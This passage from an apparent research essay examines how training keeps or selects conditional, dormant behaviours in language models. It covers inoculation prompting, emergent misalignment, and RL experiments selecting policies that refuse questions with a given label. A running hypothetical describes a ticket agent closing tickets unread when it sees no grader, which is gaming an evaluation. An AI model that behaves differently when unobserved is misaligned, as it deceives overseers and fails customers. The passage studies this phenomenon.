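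Weight decay can encourage this split because it favours a small sum of squares, and 5² + 5² = 50 is less than 10² = 100. But if the procedure exempts b from decay, b gradually grows to supply the whole amount and the dependence disappears. In our 54-bit estimate, "in training" and "deployed" were equally good conditions with opposite polarity, but gradient descent treats them differently because "in training" is on for every ticket and "deployed" is off.

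In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. Afterwards, without the instruction, the model answered unrelated questions in English, often still in capitals. The training data fitted both "always answer in Spanish" and "answer in Spanish when told to". The model behaved according to the second rule, so answering in English had survived training as a dormant branch.

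The model already knew how to follow such an instruction, so it hardly had to change to produce Spanish answers. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising and so reduces the pressure to change the model's behaviour everywhere. Several results fit this explanation:

- A model trained on insecure code can start giving malicious answers on other subjects, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. Prompts that described the bad behaviour during training greatly reduced it, but an irrelevant string in every example did not.
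- Tan and colleagues taught a smaller model to associate the name Alice with capital letters and Bob with Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked only after the model had learned them.
- A second paper with the same short title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that the more strongly a prompt brings out unwanted behaviour before training, the less of that behaviour remains afterwards.

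The irrelevant string is relevant to the b and w example because it was present throughout training, yet the bad behaviour still appeared without it. A constant cue therefore isn't enough to make most of a new behaviour conditional, at least when the cue has no prior connection with that behaviour.

These experiments also suggest measuring a rule's length by the changes it requires to the original model. By this measure, "answer in Spanish only when told to" needs almost no description because the model already does this, while "always answer in Spanish" requires a change. The rule with a condition can therefore be the shorter one. For the ticket agent, this measure would favour the exception if the starting network already tended to close tickets unread when it saw no sign of a grader. If the starting network normally tried to help customers, it would favour helping them after launch.

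Fine-tuning can leave old behaviour in place even without a special prompt. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained six open models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. They then gave the models 822 prompts from real chats and had another model score how malicious the answers were. Answers were less malicious when the prompt was further from the average training prompt, as measured in the original model's internal values. The correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

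That figure probably overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result from the best layer. They also found that rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

Good behaviour might fade in the same way with distance from the training tickets. An agent trained to resolve tickets correctly could then revert to its earlier habits on unfamiliar ones without storing any exception, but the change would be gradual. The agent would still correctly resolve a live ticket that closely resembled the training tickets, and it might fail on an odd ticket even during testing.

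### An exception that was there from the start

Barzdukas and colleagues asked what reinforcement learning does to a model that already contains several conditional policies. In their idealised version, the model picks policy i with probability wᵢ = e^(ηᵢ) / Σ e^(ηⱼ), and training adjusts only the numbers η. If rᵢ is the average reward of policy i and r̄ is the average over the whole mixture, gradient ascent changes ηᵢ at the rate

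wᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄).

Policies with less than the best reward eventually disappear. Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that if two policies tie for the best reward and one starts with a larger share, its lead keeps growing. The difference ηᵢ − ηⱼ changes at the rate (wᵢ − wⱼ) · (r* − r̄), where r* is the best reward. This rate is positive as long as policy i is ahead and some worse policy remains.

Suppose plain A starts with 60% of the probability and A with the exception has 30%, and both earn the same reward. A third policy, which earns nothing, has the other 10%. By the time the third has fallen to about 1%, plain A has 79% and A with the exception has 20%, so a lead of 2 to 1 has become 4 to 1. Under Bayes' rule the ratio would have stayed at 2 to 1. If A with the exception had started ahead, its lead would have grown instead. Length could matter by giving shorter policies a larger initial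 share, but the theorem takes the initial shares as given. It also assumes that the policies never change.

For their main experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues used Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, and multiple-choice questions labelled either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The labels had nothing to do with the questions. They first fine-tuned the model on written examples of two policies. "Alice" answers questions with label A and refuses those with label B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The model then acted as Alice or Bob with a probability of about one half each.

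They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 with label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 on the same questions with label B. Training on label B had the opposite effect. Three other language models showed the same pattern.

The researchers installed both conditional policies before reinforcement learning began. Alice's refusals on label B then spread because they came with her correct answers on label A, which earned the reward. The experiment shows that training can select a policy with a harmful dormant branch, but not that training would create one.

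It also shows how much the starting mixture can matter. The shortest policy would be to answer every question, whatever its label. The original model did roughly that, with an accuracy of about 65%, and this policy would have earned as much reward as Alice. But it was not in the mixture, and training on 480 prompts did not restore it. A longer run, or one with more weight decay, might have.

In a further experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues used years as labels. They installed three policies, which answer questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refuse later ones, in proportions of 80%, 15% and 5%. They then trained the model on questions labelled 2025. The 2025 and 2026 policies both answer these questions, but the 2025 policy had started with three times the share. It rose to 81% of the model's responses, as the theorem would lead us to expect. Training on questions labelled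 2026 then raised the 2026 policy's share to 96%. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout because none of the installed policies answered them.
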